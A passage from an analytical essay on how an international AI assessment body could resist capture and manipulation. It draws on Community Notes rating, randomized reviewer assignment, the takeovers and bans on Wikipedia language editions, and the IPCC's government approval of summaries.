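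A few very active people can have a large effect without coordinating. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's formula without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of the 152,565 visible notes, 4,587 (3%) disappeared. Notes that lose ratings often fall below the threshold, so this does not show that the ten did anything wrong. But an attacker has a good reason to become, or recruit, one of the most active raters.

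One response is to limit how much any one voter can change a score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents a voting rule and proves that it keeps each voter's effect on an item's score within a small limit set in advance. If that limit is 0.1 points, 50 false accounts can move a score by at most 5 points. But the same limit applies to 50 honest experts, and anyone who can create 500 accounts can still move the score by up to 50 points.

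Complicated formulas can also count a vote against the side it was meant to support. Laprevotte shows that a favourable rating can lower a note's score if the rater shares the note's viewpoint, and Selvam and colleagues found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise it. Members of an assessment body would be right to complain if this happened to their votes. Shahaf and colleagues argue that voters' trust depends on understanding how the voting works, which is a good reason to prefer a median wherever one is adequate.

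### Choosing reviewers at random

X's new defence works because attackers cannot choose which notes they rate for the check. Letting raters influence what they rate is also a problem at conferences when reviewers say which papers they would like to review. Two researchers can ask for each other's papers and recommend both.

*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed assigning reviewers to papers partly at random. The organisers set a maximum probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper, and software finds the assignment that best matches reviewers' expertise to papers within that limit. With a limit of 50%, a dishonest reviewer would miss the paper they wanted at least half the time. In tests on conference data, that limit kept more than 90% of the quality of the best possible match.

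An assessment body could choose at random who checks the answers to comments on a chapter. Suppose 20 members know the subject well enough, and four of them are colluding. If members volunteer for a group of five, all four can join and control it. If staff draw the five at random, the colluders get a majority in only about 3% of draws. A random draw is less useful on a topic that only six people understand, because any group of five will include all but one of them.

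### Agreement is not truth

The main objection to bridging is that opposing camps can agree on something false or fail to agree on something true. During the 2026 mayoral race in Los Angeles, a rumour spread on X that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the raters couldn't agree on facts that anyone could verify.

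This case was not unusual. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation had failed to win enough agreement (cited in *Community Notes*, 2025, a study of fact-checking in different languages). By contrast, *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that notes about scams easily win support from both sides, because hardly anyone defends a scam. So bridging works less well on questions that divide the camps, which are usually the ones an interested party cares about most.

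In a body that assesses AI, one camp might consist of people who work for or with developers. That whole camp may reject a draft's claim that some agents hide their actions, whether out of conviction or loyalty. The claim's bridging score would then fall below the threshold however good the evidence was, which would give developers a veto with only a small share of the seats.

A median can also hide the view of a correct minority. Suppose four of 40 members have read a new study that overturns the usual view, and they answer 60% while everyone else answers about 10%. Their answers would look the same if they were colluding, and the median barely moves in either case. Someone has to read their reasons to tell the difference.

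Supporters of bridging can reply that the experts could use the score only to choose what to examine first, and then judge each point on the evidence. This reply is convincing, because a mistake at that stage does much less harm. The experts lose an hour if a false point gets through, and a true point that is screened out can still reach them by another route, provided that the body has created one.

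Suppose reviewers have raised 10,000 distinct points about a draft and the experts can examine 500 in depth. They could take the 400 with the highest bridging scores and 50 nominated by groups of any three members, so that a minority can get a point examined. Staff could draw the last 50 at random from the remaining 9,550. Each of those points has only about a one in 190 chance of selection, so the draw will rarely pick up a particular good idea. But if five of the 50 turn out to be important, the scoring has probably missed several hundred more, and the experts will need to change it.

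### Ranges and named dissents

A finding reported as a single number can hide most of what the experts know. In the earlier example, 45 experts answered 2%, 40 answered 30% and 15 colluders answered 90%. A government that saw only the median, 30%, would not learn that 45 experts thought the risk was small. If the body published every answer, readers would see the three groups, and somebody would soon ask why 15 people had given the same extreme figure.

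A short summary for ministers cannot list 100 answers, but it can give a range. One false answer can stretch the range from lowest to highest as far as the scale allows. The range of the middle half of the answers is much harder to distort, with a breakdown point of 25%. In the first example, where the honest answers centre on 10%, the middle half runs from about 7% to 13% without the colluders and from about 8% to 15% with them.

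The body should also ask what each expert assumed. Those who answered 2% may have expected governments to restrict the riskiest agents, while those who answered 30% expected no new rules. In that case they may hardly disagree about the technology. The report could then give one estimate for each assumption, which would be more useful to a government deciding whether to write such rules.

Members who still disagree with a finding could publish a signed dissent. It would need to set out their evidence and what would change their minds. It should appear next to the finding, with the other authors' reply and the dissenters' declared interests. Colluders could publish a dissent too, but they would have to defend it under their own names.

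An opponent can quote a dissent to suggest that the experts cannot agree on anything. The body can limit this risk by stating how many members signed the dissent, for example three out of 40, and by keeping the main finding as firm as the evidence allows. If the three turn out to be right, those writing the next report can use the published dissent to see which evidence the other 37 underrated.

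## When moderators are captured

An open assessment body needs moderators to sort contributions, exclude people who break the rules and decide who gets more rights. Anyone who controls the moderators can have them remove real voters, and so has little need to create fake ones. The best documented cases of captured moderators come from Wikipedia. Volunteers write more than 300 language editions, and each edition largely makes its own rules and chooses its own administrators, who can block accounts and delete pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, rarely intervenes in how an edition is run.

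### The Croatian edition

For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people to find out how a few nationalists took over the Croatian Wikipedia and kept control until 2020. The founding editors gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and new administrators replaced them. For a while, one of the new administrators was practically the only active "bureaucrat", a volunteer who can appoint other administrators. Another leader arranged for his friends to become administrators and for two more to become checkusers, who can see the internet addresses behind accounts and use them to expose sockpuppets. The group therefore controlled the people who should have investigated it. One interviewee said that one of the checkusers later fabricated data to protect a suspect.

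The group settled its positions in private chats, then presented them on the site as unanimous. It blocked its critics, and cited a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had complained of far-right bias. The edition had no finished policy on when administrators could block someone, and no procedure for removing an administrator. The group also rigged elections with sockpuppets. Its best-known member, who used the name Kubura, ran about 80 sockpuppets. Under a two-thirds rule, 80 false votes are enough to defeat 40 honest opponents.

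The content moved to the right along with the administrators. Jasenovac was a concentration camp where Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime murdered Serbs, Jews and Roma during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave Holocaust deniers' estimates of the death toll the same weight as historians'. According to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, the article on Gdańsk stated for a few months that Poles had committed genocide against the city's German minority before the German invasion of 1939.

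In 2011 the researchers Kubelka and Šoštarić had experts review 250 randomly chosen Croatian articles, and the experts rated 91% of them neutral. The takeover was still at an early stage, but a random sample would probably have looked respectable later too, since few articles concern the Ustaše. Anyone auditing an AI assessment should therefore read the most disputed passages first.

### Why it took a decade

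Editors had been complaining since about 2007. In September 2013 a national newspaper put the problem on its front page, and Croatia's education minister told students not to use the edition. The same year, volunteers opened a formal discussion on Meta-Wiki, where people from all editions settle common problems. The leading administrators kept their posts for another seven years.

Outsiders were reluctant to overrule an edition that was supposed to govern itself, and few of them could read Croatian. The local editors who could have supplied evidence were often blocked or had given up. Kubura finally lost his account in November 2020, after volunteers on Meta-Wiki examined his sockpuppets and voted to ban him from every edition. Other administrators lost their rights over the following months.

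The Foundation then paid an outside expert to investigate, and published the anonymous report in June 2021. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the expert thought the group consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". So the takeover needed no government or large budget. The expert also criticised the "evident failure" of the Meta-Wiki procedure and the lack of any alternative, as Smallbones (2021) reported in *Croatian Wikipedia*. Jan Eissfeldt, a Foundation manager, conceded that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". Kharazian and colleagues wrote to two of the former administrators accused of leading the takeover, but neither replied.

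Recovery has been slow. By early 2022, more than 200 people a month were making at least five edits, but by July 2024 that number had fallen to about 135. New administrators told Kharazian and colleagues that they had little time to write better rules because they were busy with repairs and vandalism.

### How a small group takes control

The Croatian case suggests four steps:

1. **Few people do the work.** The edition averaged 181 active editors a month, and far fewer took part in running it.
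2. **Those few choose who joins them.** Newcomers could become administrators only through personal ties to the group.
3. **They remove their critics.** Each person who leaves makes the active group smaller and the next appointment easier to control.
4. **Nobody outside hears an appeal.** A blocked editor could complain only to friends of the administrator who had blocked them.

Small communities can slip into the first two steps without anyone planning it. Lodewijk, a long-standing editor of Dutch Wikipedia, wrote in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, that 50 participants is a good turnout for a policy discussion there. He argued that when the same few people decide everything, every proposal sounds like criticism of something one of them built, and newcomers stop making proposals.

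The Serbian edition started in the same month as the Croatian one and faced similar nationalist pressure. One of its founders told Kharazian and colleagues that anyone who stayed a month became an administrator and anyone who stayed two became a bureaucrat. This produced a politically mixed leadership whose members watched one another. Its editors also wrote rules for removing administrators and required voters to have had an account for at least three months. Kharazian and colleagues concluded that an edition is safest when it combines open access to power with firm limits on it.

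That conclusion rests on two editions and on interviewees who mostly opposed the takeover, and a recent case complicates it. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six administrators and very active editors of the Serbian edition from all its projects. Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias, but an experienced editor told the reporters that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not seem to work together. The Foundation gave no public reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped a second takeover or banned editors who were acting independently.

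Giving everyone moderator powers after a month would also help a patient attacker like the one who took over xz Utils. It worked in Serbia in 2003 partly because the edition was new and hardly worth attacking. An AI assessment body would do better to let many people inspect and challenge moderators' decisions, but wait longer before letting them make such decisions themselves.

### When a state may be involved

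On 13 September 2021 the Foundation banned seven users of the Chinese edition, removed the rights of 12 administrators and warned 12 more people about canvassing, according to HKFP's *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). Most of the attention focused on Wikimedians of Mainland China, an unofficial group with almost 300 members. The Foundation accused people around the group of infiltrating positions of trust, and said that some users had been "physically harmed". Earlier, someone in the group's chat had suggested reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police, though the user named on the message denied writing it.

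The group replied that the accusations lacked evidence, that its members never had a chance to answer them, and that the Foundation had ignored its accusers' political motives. It compared the claims of rigged elections to conspiracy theories about American elections. An editor who lost his administrator rights wrote in The Signpost (2021) that the Foundation would neither explain its decision nor accept an appeal.

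Maggie Dennis, the Foundation's vice president in charge of the case, also warned that outsiders could threaten honest volunteers because the volunteers were "already trusted insiders" with access to personal information. Moderators with fewer powers and no access to such information are safer, because outsiders have less to gain by threatening them.

In 2020 Saudi Arabia arrested Osama Khalid and Ziyad al-Sufiani, two doctors who edited Wikipedia. Al-Sufiani was released in 2025, but Khalid is due to stay in prison until 2034, according to Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *Offline*. In December 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa for coordinated editing on behalf of outside parties with whom they had close ties. A month later two campaign groups, Democracy for the Arab World Now and SMEX, alleged that the Saudi government had infiltrated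 Wikipedia by recruiting its senior administrators in the country.

The Foundation replied that the groups' statement contained "material inaccuracies", that the bans were unconnected to the two arrests, and that the 16 came from across the region and were not all administrators. It did not publish the evidence behind the bans, so outsiders know that it found coordinated editing but not whether a government directed it.

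### Paid accounts and open campaigns

Some people make money from moderators' decisions without controlling any moderators. In August 2015 volunteers on English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts in a network they called Orangemoody, after the first account they had found. Its operators looked for rejected draft articles about small businesses and artists. They then contacted the subjects, offered to get an article published for a fee, and in some cases asked for monthly payments to protect it afterwards. Volunteers deleted 210 of the network's articles but never publicly identified the operators, so nobody has responded to the accusation.

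An AI assessment body could attract the same business if it published which submissions it had rejected and the senders' contact details. A "consultant" could then offer a rejected company a better result. The body should keep the contact details private and state in every rejection letter that nobody can pay to change the decision.

Public relations firms also do this work, and some have government clients. In 2011 Wikipedia suspended ten accounts linked to one of these firms, Bell Pottinger in London. The firm admitted editing articles for clients but said it had done nothing illegal.

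Disputes over coordination are harder to judge when the editors involved share a cause than when a client is paying them. In January 2025 English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected group of volunteers that rules on the worst conflicts, barred eight editors from articles about Israel and Palestine, after years of dispute in which both camps were accused of coordinating off-site. The committee also created a milder penalty that limits an editor to making no more than a third of their edits on the subject. This lets knowledgeable people keep contributing but makes it harder for them to spend all day on one conflict.

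In June 2026 the English edition banned Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia. Editors accused him of urging his 90,000 followers on X to support his proposal for a project on "intellectual diversity". Sanger called the procedure a "kangaroo court", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia cofounder Larry Sanger banned from site for canvassing*. An administrator had made the procedure easier to criticize by mistakenly imposing the ban before the required 72 hours of discussion were over, so others had to lift it and impose it again later.

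Sanger's appeal was public, so it was not coordinated manipulation. Wikipedia forbids such appeals anyway because the number of people on each side affects the outcome of its discussions. An assessment body that ignores head counts would not need to ban a campaigner for making a public appeal.

### Which of these conditions an AI assessment would share

The UN panel's members cannot be blocked by a colleague, and the General Assembly appoints them. But the panel's seven working groups are small, and an open body might add editions in other languages or regional chapters that collect evidence. These would have some of the weaknesses of the Croatian edition:

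| Condition | Working group | Language edition | Regional chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few active people | Yes, about six members if each of the 40 joins one group | Yes, except in the largest languages | Probably |
| Chooses its own leaders and newcomers | Not its members, but perhaps its outside advisers | Yes, if local editors elect the moderators | Yes, unless the central body appoints them |
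| Can remove critics | No, but it can ignore them | Yes, if moderators can block accounts | It can stop inviting them |
| Outsiders can check its work | Yes, all panel members can read its drafts | Only people who read the language | Only if it publishes what it receives |

A language edition is most at risk of capture if local volunteers write their own text. The UN could avoid most of this risk by translating one approved report, because a local group could then distort the wording but not write a different history. The drawback is that Tigrinya speakers, for example, could report a mistranslated medical term but could not decide how prominently the report covered the subject.

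Regional chapters may need more attention, because their distortions would be harder to see. If a chapter receives 200 accounts of AI systems harming workers and forwards 20, the experts may assume those 20 are the complete record. Contributors should also be able to send evidence directly to the centre, and the chapter should publish how many submissions it received and why it held any back.

An AI assessment also has advantages that Wikipedia lacks. Its authors work under their own names, and the assessment body can finalize a text so that local moderators can no longer change it, whereas a Wikipedia article stays open to changes by whoever controls the administrators.

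### Terms, recalls and second opinions

**Fixed terms** require moderators to win support again to keep their role. The Swedish edition elects its administrators to one-year terms. Fixed terms would have done little in the Croatian edition, where the group could have used its sockpuppets in every election, so a body needs the checks on voters first. Frequent elections also require enough candidates. The English edition had only 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low, and the Serbian edition had ten.

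**Recall votes** let participants act between elections. Since late 2024, 25 experienced editors of the English edition have been able to petition to make an administrator win a new vote or lose the role. Twenty-five people are a tiny share of the English edition's editors, but they would have been about one in seven of the Croatian edition's monthly active editors. An organised faction could also use recalls to drive out an honest moderator. A small body could require signatures from several working groups or countries, which a single faction would find harder to collect.

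**A minimum number of moderators** makes it harder for one person to do damage. Suppose that each of three moderators has a 20% chance of secretly serving an interested party, and that these chances are independent. The rule for excluding a contributor then makes a large difference:

| Who must agree to an exclusion | Chance that compromised moderators can exclude an honest person | Chance that they can protect a dishonest one |
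|---|---|---|
| One moderator assigned to the case | 20% | 20% |
| Two of the three | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 0.8% | 49% |

A two-out-of-three rule seems sensible for ordinary cases, but the figures don't hold if the moderators are friends. Wikimedia requires any edition with checkusers to have at least two, so that they can watch each other. The Croatian edition had two, and both belonged to the group. So someone other than the existing moderators has to choose at least one of the three.

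**Comparing versions across languages** is an easy way to notice a problem, especially now that software can translate whole reports. A Spanish speaker could have seen that the Croatian article on Jasenovac differed from the others. Differences alone don't prove capture, though. Kharazian and colleagues cite research showing that the Dutch, English, Bosnian and Serbian editions each told the story of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre differently, and nobody had taken over the Dutch edition. In Croatia, people noticed the distortions years before anyone with the power to act did so, so people who spot a problem need a way to report it to someone who can overrule the local moderators.

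**Appeal to outsiders** provides that route. The Croatian case is the strongest evidence for it, because outsiders ended the takeover after local critics had failed for years. The 2021 report also advised the Croatian, Serbian and neighbouring editions to choose their administrators jointly, or even to merge, but they are still separate. An assessment body could follow the milder part of this advice by having people from other working groups or regions help choose each group's moderators and hear complaints about them.

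Nobody has tested these remedies in a controlled way. The Croatian edition improved after it adopted basic rules for administrators, but it had also just replaced the administrators, so either change could explain the improvement. Removing people does not always end the trouble. The Signpost (2023) described banned users who kept harassing editors through other websites and recruited others to help.

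### Who checks the centre

An outside authority that can remove a captured moderator can also remove an honest one. An interested party that gains control of the authority no longer has to win over local groups one at a time. Such an authority can also do harm by accident. The Signpost (2026) reported in March that security testing had set off a computer worm on Meta-Wiki.

Governments already put pressure on the Wikimedia Foundation. In August 2025 two Republican leaders of a US House committee asked it for identifying information about editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined. In November 2026 Russian prosecutors accused the Foundation of trying to "destabilise the situation" in the country and warned that they might declare it "undesirable", which would make working with it a crime, according to Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026). Eleven days later a Moscow court fined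 it 10.8 million roubles for failing to remove banned content, as Kommersant reported in *Суд оштрафовал владельца Wikipedia на 10,8 млн руб. за неудаление контента* (2026). This does not mean that the Foundation has given in, but a central office that keeps files on every accused moderator holds information that governments want. An assessment body should therefore collect as little of this information as it can and delete it on a fixed date.

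Volunteers have sometimes checked the Foundation's power. In 2019 it banned an administrator from the English edition for a year without publishing its evidence. Many editors protested and some administrators resigned. The Foundation then let the elected Arbitration Committee review the case, and the committee lifted the ban but did not restore his administrator rights. The committee could do this because the English edition is large and well organised. The Serbian editors who wrote an open letter against the bans of 2026 had no comparable body to support them.

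Some secrecy is reasonable. If the Foundation had published all its evidence in the Chinese case, it might have exposed the people who had reported threats. But it could have told each accused person which rule they had broken and let someone independent examine the file. Because the Foundation didn't explain its decisions, the mainland group could easily present itself as the victim of a political purge.

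An AI assessment body could divide power over its moderators between a central officer and a panel drawn by lot from other working groups. The officer could suspend a moderator for, say, 30 days in an emergency, but only the panel could extend the suspension, after hearing the moderator's reply. Neither could name a replacement, since an attacker who could both remove and appoint moderators would control the group. The body would then publish the rule at issue, the penalty and the panel's vote, and leave out anything that could identify a witness.

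## Government approval of the text

Some assessment bodies give governments final approval over what they publish, as the IPCC does with its Summary for Policymakers. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how sentences and figures from these summaries end up in ministers' speeches, news reports and climate negotiations. Far fewer people open the underlying chapters, which often run to more than 1,000 pages. A government that keeps a finding out of the summary hides it from most readers, even though it is still in the report.

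### How the IPCC approves a summary

Governments only "accept" the chapters of an IPCC report (IPCC, 2024), which means they consider the chapters objective and balanced but have not negotiated the wording. They "approve" the summary line by line. The scientists who lead each working group are responsible for the draft summary, and governments comment on it in writing twice before they meet.

The authors use these comments to predict which sentences governments will object to. According to De Pryck in *Governmental Approval*, they check that they can trace each statement to its evidence and look for "red lines" that a government will not cross. Some soften a sentence in advance, while others keep it and prepare to defend it.

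The approval session usually lasts a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors, who sit on a podium, and staff edit the text with tracked changes. Delegates may argue that a sentence is unclear, inaccurate or unbalanced, or that it tells governments what to do. If only a few remain unhappy after the authors reply, they and the authors form a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many remain unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group, a separate meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Whatever the group agrees goes back to the full meeting, the plenary. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak.

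The rules don't quite give every country a veto. Under the IPCC's principles, members must use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they fail, they explain their differing views and can have them recorded. Differences over science belong in the document concerned, so the summary could keep a disputed sentence and footnote the objection. But De Pryck writes that delegates dislike seeing their country named in a summary and generally prefer to have objections recorded in the minutes of the meeting. Delegates can also all agree to delete the sentence.

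The authors have more power in practice than the IPCC's rules give them. The rules provide only that lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure that the summary matches the chapters (IPCC 2013). But governments can't change a finding against the authors' wishes without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from another summary, and the authors threatened to resign. One of them, the philosopher John Broome, recalled that the threat made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative". The two sides reached agreement the next day.

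A government will struggle to put a false statement into a summary, because the authors can point to the chapter it contradicts. Removing a true statement is much easier, because the omission doesn't contradict any chapter. Even after governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may still change them to match the summary, though they must list these changes in writing.

### Berlin, April 2014

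Delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the fifth assessment's summary on cutting emissions. The authors had sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and shown how each group's emissions had changed. Rich countries had emitted the most since the industrial revolution, but their emissions had levelled off. David Victor, one of the authors, told KPBS (2014) that most of the recent growth came from upper-middle-income countries. Governments were negotiating the climate agreement they would adopt in Paris the following year, so these figures were directly relevant to which countries should do more.

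Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records the dispute in detail. A contact group argued about the income groups over three days. The authors explained that income was the most important factor they had assessed and that researchers commonly used it. Opponents replied that a World Bank classification had no place in climate policy and that a country's income at one point in time does not reflect its history. Some suggested that the authors had manipulated the science for political purposes.

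The opponents proposed other groupings, such as regions, or developed and developing countries. The authors objected that these would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low. On the last day, the authors offered to keep four similar groups but use the word "income" only in a footnote on methods, and several countries refused that too.

On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three scientists leading the working group, told the plenary that the talks had failed. The delegates agreed to his proposal to delete three figures that used income groups and one that used regions. They also could not agree on replacement text. The authors thought phrases like "some other countries" added nothing, and proposed deleting two paragraphs and part of a third. One country asked that the text at least direct readers to the relevant chapters. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt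 were among the countries that opposed this, and the delegates deleted the two chapter references as well.

Saint Lucia, Madagascar and Mexico joined the United States and Britain in regretting the loss of the figures, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that Saudi Arabia led the opposition with support from eight other countries, but its sources were anonymous.

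The authors had more success defending their finding on fossil fuels. Their draft said that burning fossil fuels accounted for 80% of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010. Saudi Arabia wanted the sentence to cover the years since 1970 and leave out the words "fossil fuels". The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility" and would make headlines. The final text added the longer period but kept the finding, attributing about 78% of the growth since 1970, and a similar share since 2000, to fossil fuels and industrial processes.

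RealClimate (2014) pointed out that the deleted figures were still in the chapters and in the Technical Summary, a longer summary for specialists that governments do not edit.

### Three readings of the same week

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by people who had worked on the report. They agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether it had damaged the IPCC.

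Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi were the most critical. They objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of work and extensive review (Pidcock, 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*). Victor told National Geographic (2014) that bodies that need consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics" and that he saw no way to fix this. Robert Stavins, another author, had complained in April about the section on international cooperation. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Resources), he described delegates suppressing text that might weaken their position in the climate negotiations.

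Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), called the complaint about government overreach misleadingly simple. They argued that approval makes the IPCC's summary partly the governments' own, which distinguishes it from many technical reports. Insulating the summary further from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy.

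Edenhofer and Jan Minx took a position between the two. They argued that the shortened summary was still scientifically credible because the authors had kept it consistent with the report. They compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators who choose the route. But in PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer warned that the IPCC would lose relevance if it could not find a way to assess climate policies in approved summaries.

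Dubash and his co-authors have a good point about the figures, because no way of grouping countries is neutral and a government may fairly ask for a different one. But this doesn't justify deleting the chapter references. A reader who distrusted the income groups could have checked them in the chapters, and the deletion only made the chapters harder to find.

The UN panel would face the same problem if governments had to approve its reports. Like the income figures, its estimates of American and Chinese AI computing power suggest who should carry the most responsibility. Under the IPCC's procedure, either government could object that computing power is the wrong measure and might well get the figures deleted without showing that they were false.

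### The leaked comments of 2021

Governments also try to change the text before they meet. In October 2021 the BBC and Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's team of journalists, reported on a leak of more than 32,000 comments on a draft of the sixth assessment's report on cutting emissions. The comments came from governments, companies and other reviewers. An adviser to the Saudi oil ministry wanted a phrase about the need for "urgent and accelerated mitigation actions" removed. An Australian official rejected the finding that countries had to close coal-fired power stations. Brazil and Argentina, which both export a lot of beef, objected to passages on eating less meat.

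The IPCC replied that comments were a normal part of its review and that authors did not have to accept them. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist who has helped write several IPCC reports, told the BBC that authors are under no pressure to accept comments. She said a comment would not get into the report if it was lobbying and the science didn't support it.

The leak showed what governments wanted, but not whether they got it, because the authors had not finished responding to the comments. The IPCC publishes all such comments with the final report, so the journalists mainly made them public earlier. That was still useful, since governments knew that the public was watching before they met to approve the summary in 2022.

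If the authors refuse a change, a government can raise the point again in the plenary. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes how references to fossil fuels and meat disappeared from one of the sixth assessment's summaries.

### The summary that governments never approved

The UN Environment Programme uses a similar procedure for its *Global Environment Outlook*, an assessment of climate, nature, pollution and land. Almost 300 scientists worked on the seventh edition. Governments met in Nairobi in October 2025 to approve its summary but failed to agree. In December the programme published the full report without an approved summary.

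Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment and once chaired the IPCC, told the BBC that a few countries had "hijacked the process". He said the United States stayed away from the meeting until the very end, then joined remotely to say it could not agree with most of the report, including what the scientists had written about climate change, fossil fuels and plastics.

Consensus depends on every government preferring a compromise to no text at all. A country that wants to sell oil but also wants a say in the summary will usually settle for a weaker sentence, but one that has no use for the summary can refuse everything, and the authors have nothing to offer it. The IPCC has so far largely avoided such deadlock. In an interview carried by SpaceDaily, an IPCC official told AFP in December 2025 that only one of its summaries had ever failed to win approval. But these sessions took place before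 the United States ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC, and governments have yet to approve any of the seventh assessment's main reports.

The scientists' work survived in Nairobi because the full report did not need governments' line-by-line approval. Any assessment body that gives governments a vote on its summary should exempt its full report in the same way, and should set a date on which the experts will publish their own summary if governments can't agree on one.

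### Does approval weaken the findings?

Few researchers who study approval sessions would now agree with John Houghton, who led the IPCC's work on the physical science for many years and wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary for political reasons. De Pryck cites accounts of Saudi Arabia and the United States trying, in the IPCC's early years, to draw attention to the remaining uncertainties, and of governments adding vague terms and caveats. In 2023 the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message of the sixth assessment's final summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. That article relies on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only media outlet the IPCC allowed into the room, so outsiders have few ways to check such accounts.

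On the other hand, De Pryck finds that most government comments make a summary clearer, and that some give theoretical statements a much-needed "reality check". Summaries also tend to get longer during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments, so governments don't mainly cut text.

The best figures come from *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026), which compares the 2022 summary on cutting emissions before and after the summary's authors dealt with governments' last written comments. Of the 3,646 comments analysed, the summary's authors worked 31% into the text, and 8% led to deletions. They deleted the word "potential" from one passage at India's request, but refused Argentina's request to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options". When the United States asked about the market shares of solar and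 wind power, they added a helpful explanation. Accepting a comment can therefore improve the text, so the 31% doesn't measure how much governments distorted it.

Crippa and Bayer also found that authors were more likely to accept a comment if it came from the government of the country where they worked. They suspect that authors hope for appointments or more public money for their field, and do not think that governments pressure individual authors. In a survey experiment, however, IPCC authors did not favour their home governments. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to the experiment's design, in which each author decided alone and could not justify the decision by referring to the full report. That is plausible, but a sceptic could treat the result as evidence against their theory. Either way, an assessment body could easily have authors from other countries answer each government's comments.

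Some critics think the summaries err in the opposite direction. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke describes a paper by Galiani and others that finds IPCC summaries make more extreme claims than the chapters. He calls the result preliminary because the researchers had not yet released their data. Both criticisms could be right, since authors may lose some of a chapter's qualifications when they compress it into one sentence, while governments remove the figures that show who is responsible.

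Comparing drafts with final texts also misses anything that authors leave out in advance because they expect governments to object. On the evidence so far, approval seems to do little harm to findings about nature and more to findings about the conduct of particular countries. An AI assessment has many findings of the second kind because so much of the industry is in two countries.

### Leaving the decision to a chair

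The UN panel publishes its reports without government approval. Governments can advise on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. That report's original rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the exact wording. A panel of experts nominated by governments comments on drafts, and the chair and the secretariat try to get its members to agree. If they fail, the chair decides, and members can have their differing views noted in a footnote or appendix.

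Those rules on who decides covered only the first report. The UK government updated its description in July 2025, while the second report was in preparation, but kept the main features. The panel, with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, advises the chair, and the report can still include dissenting views.

The second report appeared in February 2026 with the backing of about 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU. According to *Time* magazine, the United States had commented on earlier drafts but, unlike the year before, declined to back the final version. In the IPCC, such a refusal could have held up the summary. This report lost one backer, but its text did not change as a result.

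A government's backing also commits it to less here than approval does in the IPCC. The government's nominee has read the drafts and had a chance to object, but its ministers haven't agreed to the wording and can easily disown a finding later.

The weakness of this arrangement is that an interested party has to win over only the chair, who could overrule the whole panel to remove a finding. The writers could protest or resign, as the IPCC's authors threatened to do, but the chair also chooses the writers. Requiring the chair to publish a reason for overruling most of the panel would help, and so would choosing a new chair after two or three reports.

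### Letting two-thirds decide

Morse and colleagues' Oxford plan for the UN panel would also let governments vote on the text. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, which would start from the experts' text and could change it only by a two-thirds majority. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent.

Two-thirds of 40 is 26.7, so an amendment would need 27 votes. A blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a decision, would be 14 states (40 − 27 + 1).

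| Procedure | Governments needed to remove a sentence | Governments needed to stop the whole text | What one objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC consensus | 1, if the others would rather delete the sentence than record a dissent | 1, if the others will not go ahead without it | Block the sentence, or have its dissent recorded |
| Oxford plan | 27 of 40 | 14 of 40 | Add a footnote |
| International AI Safety Report | No number is enough | No number is enough | Have its nominee's view noted |
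| UN panel | No number is enough | No number is enough | Criticise the report elsewhere |

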